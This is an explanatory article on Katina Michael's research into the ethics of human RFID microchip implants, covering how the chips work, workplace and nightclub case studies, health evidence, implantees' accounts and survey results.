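# Katina Michael's Research on the Ethics of Human Microchip Implants

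## How implanted chips work and how Michael came to study them

Katina Michael is a technology scholar at the University of Sydney who has studied the implanting of identification chips in people since 1996. She has done most of this work with M.G. Michael, a theologian and historian. The chips are typically about the size of a grain of rice, and a doctor or body piercer injects them under the skin of the hand or arm. Each holds a number that identifies the person carrying it, called the implantee. Companies have offered such chips for opening doors, paying bar bills, checking train tickets and identifying unconscious patients, and enthusiasts have devised their own uses. Michael has documented these systems and interviewed people who run them or carry the chips. She argues that a device that records a person from inside the body raises ethical problems that a card in a wallet does not.

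### How a reader gets a number from a chip

The chips use radio-frequency identification (RFID), a way of reading an identifying number from a small tag by radio. Most are passive, meaning they have no battery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates one type, meant for identifying patients. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for this type lists a chip, an insertion tool and a handheld scanner.

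The scanner, or reader, sends out a weak radio field. The chip's capsule contains a coil, and when the coil is close enough to the reader, the field drives a small current through it, which switches the chip on. The chip then varies the electrical load on its coil in a pattern that encodes its number, and the reader detects this pattern as a disturbance in its own field. The chip loses power when the reader moves away. The whole process takes a fraction of a second. It works through skin because radio waves penetrate many materials and need no line of sight, as the US standards agency NIST explains in its *Guidelines for Securing RFID Systems*.

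By itself the number says nothing about anyone. The current US regulation, eCFR's *Implantable radiofrequency transponder system for patient identification and health information*, specifies that the implant only stores a code, and that the patient's identity and health record sit in a database which the code opens. NIST describes RFID systems in general in the same layered way: tags and readers at the front, computers that store and analyse the readings behind them, and sometimes a further layer that shares data between organisations. (Some tags also have memory for extra data. Many newer hand implants use near-field communication, or NFC, the short-range form of RFID found in phones and payment cards.)

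The database for a locked door needs to record whose number it is and which doors it opens. The reader passes the number to a computer, which looks it up and either opens the lock or keeps it shut. An employer who already uses access cards would have to change very little. Masters and Michael (2007) pointed out in *Lend me your arms* that a chip in an arm can hold the same information as the chip in a card and triggers the reader in the same way.

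Whoever runs the database behind an implanted chip can change what the implant does without touching the person who has it. In her 2017 editorial *Go “Get Chipped”*, published in the engineering society magazine *Technology and Society*, Michael recounts an artwork from 1997 in which Eduardo Kac injected a chip above his left ankle during a live internet broadcast and then registered himself in a database for pets. That database linked the chip's number to Kac, but another could have linked the same number to a bank account or a hospital file.

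### Reader logs and live tracking

A passive chip cannot track its bearer continuously because it has no power between readings, no receiver for satellite signals, and no transmitter strong enough to reach a phone network. A satellite tracker needs a receiver to work out its position, a transmitter to send that position, and a battery to run both. NIST therefore lists satellite tracking as a separate technology from RFID.

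Inventors have long wanted to combine implants with satellite tracking. Masters and Michael cite a 1997 US patent for a "Personal Tracking and Recovery System" to be implanted in people, but found no evidence that anyone had built it. The obstacles they name are shrinking the satellite hardware and recharging a powered tag safely inside the body. They are less careful when they report that an 11-year-old girl had already received a battery-powered chip so that her mother could track her. In the headline of the newspaper story they cite, she was only "to get" one.

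Each time a passive chip is read, the computer connected to the reader can log the chip's number, the time and which reader was used, and keep that entry indefinitely. The simple chip the FDA describes stores no history of its own, so whoever operates the readers holds the log, and the implantee carries no copy.

If the readers are close together, the log begins to resemble tracking. On 24 August 1998, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, had a chip implanted for an experiment he named Cyborg 1.0. Doors that normally required a smart card opened as he approached, lights came on when he entered a room, and his computer greeted him. According to Technology and Society, readers in his department's corridors also fed an interactive map that showed where he was as he walked. The chip could not reveal his location outside the range of the building's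 readers. He kept it for nine days, because a direct blow could have shattered the glass casing and damaged nerves and tissue. Masters and Michael called him the first recorded person with an RFID implant, but Michael's later editorial says Kac was the first and Warwick was the first academic.

For comparison, Michael once gave her students three days of her own satellite-positioning data, with coordinates, altitude, direction of travel and a time stamp every 30 seconds. A complete trace at that rate would hold 8,640 points. An office worker's chip, read at the front door and a few inner ones, might produce a few dozen lines in the same three days. The satellite data was more detailed but contained errors. Michael told Coda Story that her students wrongly concluded from it that she had gone from Kiama in Australia to Derby in England and back within days, and had driven at 260 kilometres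 an hour. A door log would be unlikely to contain that kind of error, because the reader is fixed in place. However, Masters and Michael mention research showing that some RFID chips can be cloned, and a cloned chip would log its owner at a door the owner never went near.

A passive chip cannot track someone live. In that sense, the common reassurance that these implants "are not tracking devices", given by a University of Melbourne researcher in Pursuit's *Superhuman abilities could lurk under your skin*, is right. But it leaves out a privacy risk described in NIST's guidelines. As readers multiply and organisations combine their records, they can infer who a person is and where that person has been, and build a profile. The risk to any one implantee depends on how many readers recognise the chip and who holds the logs.

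Pacemakers are yet another class of device, because they carry their own power and act on the body by sending electrical pulses to the heart. *The future prospects of embedded microchips in humans as unique identifiers* (Michael and Michael, 2013) is mainly about passive tags, which it distinguishes from heart pacemakers, brain pacemakers for conditions such as epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and the sensors that surgeons place in artificial knees and hips. The Melbourne researcher in Pursuit instead classifies devices by motive, using "implant" for what a patient needs and "insertable" for what a person chooses. The two tests can give different results. A passive chip that leads to a medical record treats nothing, yet US law regulates it as a medical device. The motive test matters more for ethics, because a person may not survive without a pacemaker but can replace a door chip with a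 key.

### From a student project to a research programme

Michael began this research in 1996 with her final-year project for an information technology degree at the University of Technology Sydney. She examined whether government identifiers might one day be implanted in the human body. Jenny Edwards supervised the project, and Michael credits the Australian work of Roger Clarke and Simon Davies, both critics of surveillance, as a strong influence.

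That December she joined the telecommunications manufacturer Nortel Networks as a graduate engineer, and she stayed until 2001. Nortel sponsored Warwick's experiment, which Michael learned about from a short column on the back page of the company newspaper. She had already started a doctorate on smart cards in government. She recalls in Technology and Society that she widened it to cover the major automatic identification technologies, including chip implants.

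The finished thesis, *The technological trajectory of the automatic identification industry* (Michael, 2003), compared bar codes, magnetic-stripe cards, smart cards, biometrics and RFID tags as five case studies. Its main finding was that the five kept separate roles while increasingly borrowing from and merging with one another, contrary to the popular idea that one dominant technology replaces the rest. On that view, implants could spread alongside cards and fingerprints without displacing them. The thesis was mostly a study of innovation, but it ended with a call for safeguards against misuse, especially where wearable computers and implants are used to track and monitor people.

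Michael became a lecturer at the University of Wollongong, south of Sydney, in 2002 and a full professor there in 2015. Much of her implant research dates from these years, and a good deal of it is joint work. M.G. Michael, who also taught at Wollongong, coined the term "uberveillance" in 2006 for surveillance by devices embedded in the body. He interviewed Warwick in 2007, and he and Katina Michael produced two large reference volumes and many papers together. Students also contributed. Katina Michael's *CV* lists two honours theses from 2007 that she supervised, one on the social implications of chip implants and one on the American law of microchipping. The earliest thesis on implants, written by Amelia Masters in 2003, underlies the classification that Katina Michael still uses.

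Michael's main grant from the Australian Research Council ran from 2008 to 2012 and was worth $191,912. Its public summary, Research Data Australia's *Toward the Regulation of the Location-Based Services Industry*, concerns the location data that mobile phones generate and never mentions implants. But she told Coda Story that the grant covered both subjects, and Michael and Michael list its number on their 2013 paper about implanted identifiers. Phone records and logs from implant readers raise a similar question about who may keep a history of someone's movements.

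Michael moved to Arizona State University in August 2018, and the Social Cyber Institute's *Professor Katina Michael* profile dates her joint professorship there to 2018–2024. She is now professor of Strategy, Innovation and Technology at the University of Sydney Business School, according to Technology and Society's *Katina Michael Biography and Abstracts* (2026). The University of Sydney's *MBA (Technology and Digital Strategy) Webinar* notice for August 2026 lists her as the degree's director.

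### Control, convenience and care

Masters and Michael sort the uses of implanted chips into three classes. They first published this classification in a 2005 workshop paper, *Humancentric applications of RFID implants*, and set it out at length in the 2007 journal article.

Control covers any use that gives an implantee power over some aspect of life, or that gives a third party power over the implantee. An implanted workplace access pass is an example. Convenience covers uses that make tasks easier, such as Warwick's self-opening doors. Care covers uses connected with medicine, health or wellbeing, such as a number that lets hospital staff find the records of a patient who cannot speak. This works only if the hospital has a compatible reader and the staff know where on the body to point it. In the mid-2000s, Masters and Michael found no common standard for the readers or for where the chip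 is implanted.

The definition of control covers both giving power to the person with the implant and monitoring that person. An employee's chip opens the laboratory door, and the employer learns from the same reading when the employee arrived. Masters and Michael described this as a move from permission to supervision. They also expected one chip to serve several classes at once. For example, a truck driver's implant could unlock the cab, help monitor the driver's health, identify the driver to roadside assistance and report on the driver to the fleet manager.

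The authors call their method usability context analysis. Like a case study, it examines something current in its real setting and draws on several kinds of source, but its unit of analysis is an application or an area of application, never an individual or an organisation. This suited their question of what had been developed so far. The method can establish that a payment or access system exists and what it requires, but not how many people use it or whether they regret it. The material was also thin. The authors complain that most of the literature was journalism, and several of their examples involve no implant: ankle bracelets on parolees, tags in Japanese schoolchildren's backpacks, and a phone cover that paid for hamburgers. Those examples show what RFID and related tracking systems could do at the time, but they are weaker evidence about what people will accept having implanted.

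Masters and Michael's best-known finding is that control dominates the other two classes, convenience and care. This is partly because of how they define control. If it includes an implantee's power over "an aspect of their lives", then a light that switches on for its owner counts as control as well as convenience, and so does a sensor that helps a diabetic manage blood sugar. Later in the article, they use the term more narrowly, pairing control with governments, private enterprise and mandatory use, and convenience and care with voluntary use. Hobbyist implantees, such as Amal Graafstra, who wrote the book *RFID Toys* and later co-wrote a paper with the Michaels, don't fit that pairing. They choose their chips and build or control the systems that read them, so they have control in the first sense without any mandate. The finding is much more persuasive when it means that almost any identification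 system can be used to supervise people, as in the example of the employee's door.

Michael later added a fourth C, the "cool factor", in her interview with Coda Story, while maintaining that control remains the dominant theme whatever the application. The addition fits other accounts of why people get chips. Pursuit describes a man who had an NFC chip inserted because he was curious about the technology, and Michael's *Go “Get Chipped”* (2018), in Technology and Society, describes journalists who got chips to briefly shock their audiences. The cool factor is a motive, whereas the original three Cs are classes of use. A study of applications would have trouble detecting it without asking people why they got their chips, because a chip implanted for fun opens a door in the same way as any other.

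Michael's research combines case studies of organisations that chipped customers or staff, interviews with implantees and with people who built the systems, surveys, and ethical argument, which often uses short scenarios of how a plausible future system might operate. A case study can document what one company did, and an interview can bring out why a particular person agreed to a chip or refused one. Surveys reach more people, though Michael warned in Technology and Society that the published ones measured different things among respondents with very different knowledge of the technology. A scenario can show that a harm is possible with a given design, but not how often it would occur.

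## Case studies of chipped customers, employees and patients

In June 2009 Michael interviewed two people who had set up chip systems for others to use. One was the IT manager of the Baja Beach Club, a nightclub in Barcelona. The other was Gary Retherford, a security consultant who had brought implants to CityWatcher, a small video surveillance company in Cincinnati, Ohio. Michael and Michael (2012) turned each interview into a case study in *Implementing 'Namebers' using microchip implants*. Both businesses used the VeriChip, which held a 16-digit number and was the first chip marketed for implanting in people.

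### The Baja Beach Club

The club offered the chip to favoured customers as a pass to its VIP lounge and a way to pay for drinks. According to Parloff (2004), in *For VIPs, this implant is a must*, the chip went into the upper left arm, and customers bought drinks by holding that arm up to a handheld reader. They settled the bill later. A computer replaced the guest list at the lounge door. Purcell, in *Techno-generation*, describes the club's director, Conrad Chase, rolling up his sleeve to scan his own arm and mentioning that some staff also had the implant. Counts of the club's adopters may therefore include employees as well as customers.

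Few customers got the implant at first. Parloff counted six in May 2004. Security Sales' *Spanish Nightclub Embeds RFID Chips in Customers* (2004), relaying a CNN report, put the number at ten in June, including Chase. Michael and Michael's chapter reports 12 by the end of that year and about 100 in all. These figures are consistent and imply that only about two people joined in the second half of 2004.

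The accounts conflict on other details. The chapter dates the scheme's launch to August 2004, but Parloff's article, which dates it to March, came out in May, so the magazine must be right. The IT manager also said that the club didn't charge, whereas Security Sales gave a price of 125 euros. This discrepancy is harder to resolve, since the club could have advertised a fee and waived it for regulars.

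Enrolment was laborious, and Michael and Michael (2010), in *The diffusion of RFID implants for access control and epayments*, blame the complexity of the technology at the trial stage for its slow spread. They draw on Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which people adopt an innovation more readily if it is simple and they can try it before committing themselves. An injected chip can't be tried in this way. Chase gave Parloff another explanation: customers were keenest at about two in the morning, after a night of drinking, which was "not the right atmosphere" for the procedure. Their drinking also made it a bad time to ask for consent. The 2010 paper relies on the interview with the IT manager and on documents found online, so it doesn't show how much either obstacle deterred customers.

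When the club closed, the chips stayed in people's bodies. People could no longer use them to open or pay for anything, but a compatible reader could still have read their numbers. Taking the chip out was harder than putting it in, because the VeriChip had an anti-migration coating that bonded it to tissue.

### CityWatcher

CityWatcher filmed premises for small businesses and passed the video to the police. Its owner had security problems, and Retherford, who ran the firm Six Sigma Security, found the VeriChip online while looking for ways to track assets. He gives his own account in Technology and Society's *Human Microchipping, Past, Present, and … Future?* (2017). He called the manufacturer, which made some design changes at his request and sent a prototype. The chip opened CityWatcher's locked server room, and employees who did not want an implant could carry a chip on a key ring.

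The chips were easy to connect to the existing security system. Retherford writes that the project was also meant to show how society would react. He sent out a press release on 6 February 2006, and for two weeks many of the company's employees gave radio and television interviews. Because the scheme was a public demonstration as well as a way to control access, it is a poor guide to what staff would do if an employer introduced chips quietly.

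It is unclear how many people at CityWatcher had the implant, and the chapter's own counts differ. In February 2006, Boing Boing's *Surveillance company employees get chipped*, relaying the Cincinnati Enquirer, reported two, including the chief executive, Sean Darks. In July, Entrepreneur's *Latest Trends in Biometrics* reported three, Darks and two employees, and said two more employees had chosen key chains. Both reports could be right if someone received a chip in between, possibly the woman the chapter describes as agreeing only after colleagues had received theirs.

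Darks told the Enquirer that the chip let employees pass the readers without holding up a key chain or card, and he told Entrepreneur that implants let him tightly control access to secure areas. The claim about convenience is more convincing. If two colleagues were opening the same doors with key chains, a thief could still steal one, so the implants did little to make the room more secure. Graveling, Winski and Dixon (2018), in *The Use of Chip Implants for Workers*, a study for the European Parliament, add that someone later found a weakness hackers could exploit, and that CityWatcher said it had not known about it.

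Retherford predicted to Michael that acceptance would rise from 20% to 80%. He still held a version of this view in 2017, when he wrote that people seemed more willing once they had got past their unease "by watching others go first". The woman at CityWatcher fits this pattern, but Retherford was promoting the technology and generalising from a tiny workforce.

The interviews are good evidence of how the two systems worked, because an IT manager knows what it took to enrol a customer and Retherford knows what his client wanted. They are much weaker evidence about everyone else. Michael heard CityWatcher's staff's reasons for refusing only through the man who had brought in the chips, and no customer of the club told her what it was like to carry a chip that had stopped being useful. Informants can also misremember, as the wrong launch date for the Barcelona scheme suggests, and with one informant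 per case, only outside documents can catch such errors. Because both cases were chosen for having adopted implants, they are not evidence of how often businesses consider the idea and drop it.

### VeriMed and the emergency room

The main market for the VeriChip was medical. *Microchip implants for humans as unique identifiers* (Michael, Michael and Ip, 2008) describes the manufacturer's VeriMed service, which was for people who might arrive at a hospital unable to explain their condition because they had collapsed, lost their memory, or had a medical history too complicated to recall. The manufacturer kept their records in its own registry. The chip cost US$200 and storing the record cost $10 a month, for a total of $320 in the first year.

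By 2008 more than 2,000 people had identification implants, most of them from VeriChip, and over 900 medical facilities had registered and had readers. Most of those facilities did not routinely scan patients, and they had little reason to. Even if all 2,000 recipients had lived in the United States, which then had about 300 million people, a hospital that scanned everyone would have found a chip in roughly one patient in 150,000, assuming chipped people needed hospital no more than anyone else. But the chip does not help a patient whom nobody scans. A medical bracelet avoids this problem because staff can see it, and the medical information charity MedicAlert argued that cheaper, non-invasive methods made an implant unnecessary.

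Michael and colleagues list other ways the service could fail, including a typing error in the registry, a power cut and a network fault. They accept that the technology could save lives, but give no count of emergencies in which it did. They also ask what happens to a patient who cancels the subscription after a year, since the chip would still be in the patient's body.

Sources give different dates for the US clearance of the VeriChip, partly because the process had several stages. The FDA received Digital Angel Corporation's application on 4 August 2004 and granted it on 12 October, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN040007*, a copy of the agency's record. The FDA published the classification as a rule that December, and the rule took effect on 10 January 2005. The best single date is 12 October 2004, when the classification itself took effect.

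The FDA used its "De Novo" route, which is for new types of device that pose a low or moderate risk. It put the chip in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, with special controls set out in its *Class II Special Controls Guidance Document*, which covers topics including sterility, electrical safety, labelling and compatibility with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, later devices of the same type are exempt, within certain limits, from premarket notification, the usual process before sale. Michael and colleagues, like many others, call the chip "FDA approved", but the agency reserves "approval" for a more demanding review that applies mostly to high-risk devices. The chip's intended use did not include paying bar tabs, and the Baja Beach Club had started chipping customers about seven months before the FDA's decision.

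### The tumour studies and other health evidence

The most serious health dispute was about cancer. Veterinary and toxicology studies had found malignant tumours in animals with chips similar to the VeriChip. The company's chief executive replied that the technology had been used for more than 15 years and that no VeriMed subscriber had complained. This was weak reassurance, because commercial implants for people began only in 2003. Most of those 15 years must have been experience with animals, and a few years without complaints can't rule out a slow-developing disease.

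Graveling and colleagues examined the animal studies in a 2010 review by Katherine Albrecht, a privacy campaigner who also opposed implants on religious grounds. Albrecht had concluded that the chips clearly caused cancer in mice and rats and appeared to do so in dogs. The tumour rates were mostly low. One study found tumours in 36 of 4,279 mice and another in 16 of 800, while two studies of more than 1,000 rats each found rates below 1%. The highest rate was about 10% (18 of 177 mice), but researchers had bred that strain to lack a tumour-suppressing gene. Experiments on 1,260 mice from another strain bred for cancer testing found 52 tumours.

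A likely mechanism is a foreign-body reaction, in which tissue around a lasting object turns cancerous whatever its material. Doctors have reported a few such cases in humans, around objects other than chips. Graveling and colleagues judge the risk from chips to be "at most minimal", partly because many of the rodents were unusually susceptible and partly because earlier work in other strains and species had found no tumours. They also quote a 2014 review of implant materials that calls it "scientifically invalid" to extrapolate from rodent tumours to people. If that is right, an absence of tumours in rodents wouldn't show that chips are safe for people either. Nobody had systematically studied the health of human implantees when the European study came out, so its low estimate of the risk, though reasonable, is inferred from indirect evidence.

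The other health findings are less alarming. In an experiment that used a gel-filled model of the body, an MRI scanner warmed implanted chips by about 0.4°C and pulled on them with roughly 1/2,000 of the force needed to dislodge one in a sheep. A chip can obscure a small part of the scan image, which matters little in a hand or arm. Implantees have described chips shifting to line up with nearby tissue, but no one has collected these reports systematically. Researchers have also done little formal study of removal. In accounts gathered for the European Parliament, some people dismissed it as trivial, while others expected considerable surgery because connective tissue had grown around the chip.

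Consent is a separate question from the true level of risk, because a patient could reasonably accept a very small risk and still object to hearing about it only afterwards. Graveling and colleagues cite Foster and Jaeger, who wrote on the ethics of implants, as suggesting that human wearers were not necessarily told about the rodent tumours at first.

PositiveID, which by then owned VeriChip, stopped marketing it in 2010, apparently because of "poor acceptance". Digital Angel, a minority partner, kept selling implantable chips for a time but also left the human market after a merger. The eCFR still listed the regulation for this category of product in June 2026.

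### Epicenter and Three Square Market

Workplace implants returned in the mid-2010s. The new chips used NFC and usually went into the hand, between the thumb and forefinger, and their sellers now stressed convenience more than safety.

Epicenter, a shared workspace for technology companies in Stockholm, became the best-known example. About 150 people there had received chips by the start of 2015. 2SER's *Human microchips*, an Australian radio item in which Michael stressed the importance of personal choice, calls them employees and says they used the chips to open doors, operate photocopiers and pay in the café. Most can't have been Epicenter's own staff. The company had 12 employees, and six of them had the implant, as did the chief executive, Patrick Mesterton, according to The Walker Group's *No ID Badge Required, Biometrics in the Office*, which relays a Washington Post interview. A further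 75 people with no direct link to Epicenter got chips at its open events. Whether the recipients were Epicenter's employees matters because a landlord can put much less pressure on a tenant's staff than an employer can on its own. Mesterton said his motive was simply that the technology was interesting to play with.

In August 2017, Three Square Market, a technology company in Wisconsin, began offering its employees a chip implant that opened doors, logged them on to computers and let them pay for snacks. About 60% accepted, according to Communications of the ACM, and the company offered a wristband as an alternative.

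These figures allow a rough check on Retherford's prediction. Half of the four CityWatcher employees mentioned by Entrepreneur took the implant, as did half of Epicenter's 12, so all three firms ended up well above 20% and short of 80%. The boss at each firm also had a chip, which should have made the influence of example unusually strong. The figures don't show change over time, however. Testing Retherford's claim that early adopters bring in the rest would take a count in the first month and another a year or two later.

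Three Square Market's president, Patrick McMullan, told Communications of the ACM that he had turned down requests for chips to track people. The same article reports that his company was developing a chip that would charge from body heat and could add active tracking for medical purposes. This is a small example of what critics call function creep, the spread of a system to purposes its users did not agree to. The medical aim may be sincere, but an employee who accepted a chip to buy snacks would need to be asked again before being tracked.

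Rosalyn Berne, a bioethicist interviewed in UVA Today's *Cool or Creepy?*, asked what would happen to the status and opportunities of staff who declined. The 60% figure gives her question some force, because when most colleagues have agreed, those who decline are a visible minority, even if nobody intends to penalise them.

It is uncertain how many people had implants by then, because most of the estimates came from companies that sold or promoted them. McMullan's company told the European researchers that it had chipped around 1,000 people and that 5,000 was a reasonable guess for the worldwide total. Two years earlier, Dangerous Things, which sells implant kits online, had put that total at 10,000. Estimates for Sweden ranged from 2,000 to 3,000. Michael warned in a 2018 Technology and Society editorial that readers should watch for vested interests behind claims about implants, and her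 warning applies to these estimates.

She also described the period as one of "normalization", with implants moving from the weird towards something people feel they can't live without. Sweden provided some support for this, as the rail company SJ let passengers who already had chips use them as tickets. But the evidence was mixed even among enthusiasts. In January 2016 Andreas Sjöström used a chip in his hand as his boarding pass for a flight from Stockholm to Paris. The test worked, but he told Michael in Technology and Society's *Microchipping People Is a “Bad Idea”* that it had convinced him the chips had limited use and were less efficient than the alternatives. It is unclear how many of the chips from Epicenter and Three Square Market are still in use.

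### The European Parliament's assessment

The European Parliament's employment committee commissioned the study by Graveling and colleagues as these schemes were attracting attention. The researchers searched press and internet reports and telephoned companies that supplied chips. They had much the same problem as Michael, because their best informants had a commercial interest in the technology. They found that very few companies had adopted implants, almost all on a voluntary basis.

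The possible exception was the office of Mexico's attorney general, where staff reportedly needed a chip to enter a new anti-crime information centre. Early reports mentioned 160 people, while a later one mentioned the attorney general and 18 staff. In her 2017 editorial in Technology and Society, Michael counts this among VeriChip's high-profile successes, but mistakenly places the attorney general in New Mexico. None of the accounts establishes whether the staff could refuse, which is unfortunate because this case would reveal the most about compulsion.

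According to the study, employers in ordinary workplaces can undermine consent without ordering workers to take the chip. Workers may fear losing their only income, or suspect that promotion will go to colleagues who have shown loyalty by being chipped. The study also notes the opposite worry, that protecting adults from their own free decisions can be patronising. It recommends a "waiting game" unless an overwhelming need for implants appears.

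By their legal analysis, that need is hard to show, because an employer who interferes with a worker's private life is likely to lose in court under European human rights law if a less restrictive method would have achieved the same aim. CityWatcher offered a key ring as an alternative to the chip, and Three Square Market offered a wristband. These alternatives made the schemes voluntary, but they also show that neither company needed implants to let employees open doors.

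## What implantees and survey respondents say

Michael learned more about carrying a chip from hobbyists than she could from her company case studies. Her main informant was Amal Graafstra, an American with a chip in each hand.

### Amal Graafstra and the chip he controls

Graafstra told Ginsberg (2008), in *The Present Tense*, that his keys and bank cards were only ways of identifying him to a lock or an account, and that he wanted to stop carrying them. Graafstra (2007) wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that with a wave of his hand he could unlock his house and car, switch off the car's alarm and ride off on his motorcycle. He and his girlfriend, Jennifer Tomblin, also put a reader on her door and added his number to its list of authorised users. Tomblin used a key card at first, but after a few weeks she told him she wanted to open the door with her hand too.

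People often asked Graafstra why he hadn't used biometrics, which identify a person by fingerprint or face and need no implant. He admitted to some "Big Brother paranoia" and said he would rather live in a surveillance society built on RFID tags, because people can opt out of a tag. That argument works for his own chips, which lie just under the skin and work with readers he programs himself. It is much weaker for the VeriChip, because Graafstra told Michael and colleagues that this chip sat too deep and soon became part of the body, so it couldn't be removed without harm.

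In *Amal Graafstra The Do-It-Yourselfer RFID Implantee*, Ip, Michael and Michael (2008) studied Graafstra through an interview and documents, most of them online. They concluded that hobbyists tend to be technically competent and particularly aware of the ethical issues. Hobbyists were also usually critical of commercial subscription implants, which surprised the researchers, and valued consent and the ability to opt in or out. Their criticism is less surprising if they like implants for the control they provide, since a VeriMed subscriber depended on the company's database. But the study generalizes about hobbyists from one man, the most prominent of them, who had more reason than most to think about the ethics because he had to defend his implants in public.

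Graafstra co-wrote the Michaels' 2010 paper on the hobbyist subculture, so the paper is an insider's account and can't serve as an independent check on the earlier study. He and the Michaels describe two kinds of motive. Some hobbyists want help with daily tasks such as unlocking doors, and others find an implant "cool" and see it as part of modifying their bodies. The three also concede that implants suit some lifestyles and not others.

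### From hobbyist to seller

In 2013 Graafstra founded the implant seller Dangerous Things. Future Grind's *Implanted Identity with Amal Graafstra* credits him with creating the first implantable NFC tag that year. According to the trade publication SCDigest, the company had sold more than 10,000 chips and kits by June 2016. A kit cost about $100 and contained a tag, an antiseptic and an injection tool.

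Those figures are hard to reconcile. Ten thousand kits at full price would have brought in about $1 million, but the company's revenue was about $150,000 in 2015 and, based on the growth rate SCDigest gives, about $100,000 in 2014. Many of the sales may have been cheaper items. Sales are also a poor measure of how many people have implants, because some buyers may inject two chips and others none.

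In *RFID/NFC Implants for Bitcoin Transactions*, Michael (2016) interviewed Graafstra about his next product, UKI, an NFC implant for identity, security and payments. He told her it was time to sell to the general population as well as to technology enthusiasts. He still based his argument on control, saying that companies own people's online identities and that an implant could give users more say over their own transactions. Dangerous Things' *UKI implant announced* also argues for the implant on security grounds, saying that phones often store cryptographic keys with almost no protection and that attackers can intercept codes sent by text message.

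Graafstra built the readers on his own doors, but a customer who pays by implant needs a payment network to accept it and a company to keep the service running. Customers of UKI, later renamed VivoKey, would therefore take on some of the dependence that hobbyists disliked in the VeriChip. Their implants would still be easier to remove than the VeriChip, but Michael complained in Technology and Society that sellers of do-it-yourself chips, whom she did not name, offered no removal service and left customers to find a doctor or a body modification shop.

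### Andreas Sjöström's change of mind

Andreas Sjöström, who used a chip in his hand as a boarding pass in 2016, was chief technology officer for Scandinavia at the consultancies Sogeti and Capgemini. He got the implant to find out which uses made sense. He told Michael in 2018 that he would have continued if he had not "quickly concluded that it doesn't work very well", partly because the systems behind the readers followed no common standard. He mocked enthusiasts who get a photocopier to recognise their chip on the fifteenth try and ignore the two minutes it took. He expected the practice to fade because, he said, an implant "doesn't add any value".

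Two years after the flight, Sjöström still had the chip. A hand surgeon in Stockholm, who had heard such requests before, told him removal would be no problem. Sjöström planned to film the operation and have the surgeon make it bloodier than necessary to put other people off. But he wasn't against implants in general. He thought many people would accept a sensor in the bloodstream if it could warn them three days before a stroke.

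This is good evidence about usefulness, because a technology executive who had staged a public demonstration had a strong incentive to call it a success. John Halamka, a doctor and hospital chief information officer who received a VeriChip soon after it went on sale, reached a similar view. He helped show in 2006 that the chip could be cloned, and said in 2009 that the public would never widely accept such implants. He kept his own, which he called "easy to insert but challenging to remove".

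Sjöström gives less support to Michael's wider argument than her commentary suggests. She writes that he believes the consequences for uberveillance, security and health far outweigh the benefits. In the published interview, which is abridged, his reasons are mainly practical, and he dismisses the fear of government monitoring as a misunderstanding of the technology. He takes security concerns seriously, though, and says they made up most of the hostile comments he received online. Some of Michael's questions were also leading. She asked him why an implant was "just not worth it", and told him she refused to have one herself.

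### Implantees in other researchers' studies

For *Giving Meaning to RFID and Cochlear Implants* (2014), Wagemakers, van Zoonen and Turner interviewed eight people with RFID implants and 13 Dutch users of cochlear implants, which restore some hearing through electrodes in the inner ear. The RFID users were all men, five of them American. Both groups described their implants as tools and as part of themselves. The cochlear users wanted to function like other people, and most were wary of technology that does more than repair the body. Several RFID users, however, saw the chip as an upgrade, and some gave reasons for having it that didn't involve its functions.

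One RFID user, Randall, said he had simply moved an access card from his "pants pocket" to his "skin pocket", and the group generally saw no significant difference between implanted tags and external devices with similar functions. This view directly challenges Michael's claim that an implant raises problems a card in a wallet does not. But another man, Steven, had taken his chip out and felt he was removing part of himself. He missed it "immensely", even apart from its uses. Few people would describe losing an access card that way, so Steven's account supports Michael's view that putting a device inside the body changes a person's relationship to it. It also supports Graafstra's claim that a hobbyist can have a chip removed.

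Tamara Banbury, a researcher at Carleton University in Canada who has a chip in each hand, calls people like herself "voluntary cyborgs", partly to separate them from theories about forced chipping. In a 2020 essay for The Conversation, Banbury argues that chips are useless for covert surveillance and that smartphones already do the tracking people fear. On consent, though, Banbury's view is close to Michael's. Banbury is "very concerned" that people may one day receive implants without their consent, and wants bodily autonomy to become a legally recognised human right, which would protect both those who want an implant and those who refuse one.

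All of these people volunteered, which probably makes the evidence too favourable. People who like their chips are more likely to join forums, post videos and agree to interviews than people who had one removed and lost interest. Interviews with volunteers also can't show how employees feel when their boss suggests a chip. The studies overlap, despite having different authors. Wagemakers and colleagues found some of their RFID interviewees through Graafstra's network, and one of Banbury's chips uses an app from Graafstra's company VivoKey. Finding other hobbyists was hard, partly because their forum, The Tagged, withdrew from public view after strangers accused members of heralding the "mark of the beast", according to *A Brief Overview of Non-Medical Implants between 1997-2013 (Part 1)* in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine.

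### Small business owners in four countries

In *Perceived barriers for implanting microchips in humans*, Perakslis, Michael and colleagues (2014) asked 453 small business owners in Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States what they saw as the greatest barriers to using chip implants for access control in organisations. The owners could choose from six barriers, and the researchers ran a chi-square test on each to see whether the answers differed by country.

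A chi-square test compares the number of people in each country who gave a particular answer with the number expected if country made no difference. It adds up the differences between the actual and expected counts, allowing for the size of each group. The larger the total, the harder it is to attribute the differences to chance. With four countries, a total above about 7.8 would occur by chance alone less than one time in 20.

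The total was 31.21 for the right to control one's own body, 11.86 for technological problems and 10.88 for unknown health risks. The answers did not differ significantly on religious objections, the social divide between people with and without technology, or cultural taboos against cutting the skin. The result on bodily control is by far the strongest. Running six tests makes a false positive more likely, and under a common correction for this, the result on technological problems is only just significant and the result on health risks is not significant.

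These totals don't measure how many owners saw a barrier. The health result could come from four countries where most owners worried about health or from four where few did. Religious objections could have been common in every country and still have produced no significant difference.

In *Indian Millennials*, Perakslis and Michael also reported how many of the owners surveyed thought implants were a more secure way to identify employees.

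| Country | Owners asked | Answered yes | Expected if country made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 111 | 46 (41%) | 19.8 |
| Australia | 114 | 15 (13%) | 20.4 |
| United States | 117 | 11 (9%) | 20.9 |
| United Kingdom | 111 | 9 (8%) | 19.8 |

India accounts for about three quarters of the chi-square total of 56.64. Even so, most Indian owners said no, as did 82% of the whole sample. Retherford had predicted that 80% of people would come to accept implants, but people can believe a chip is secure without agreeing to have one.

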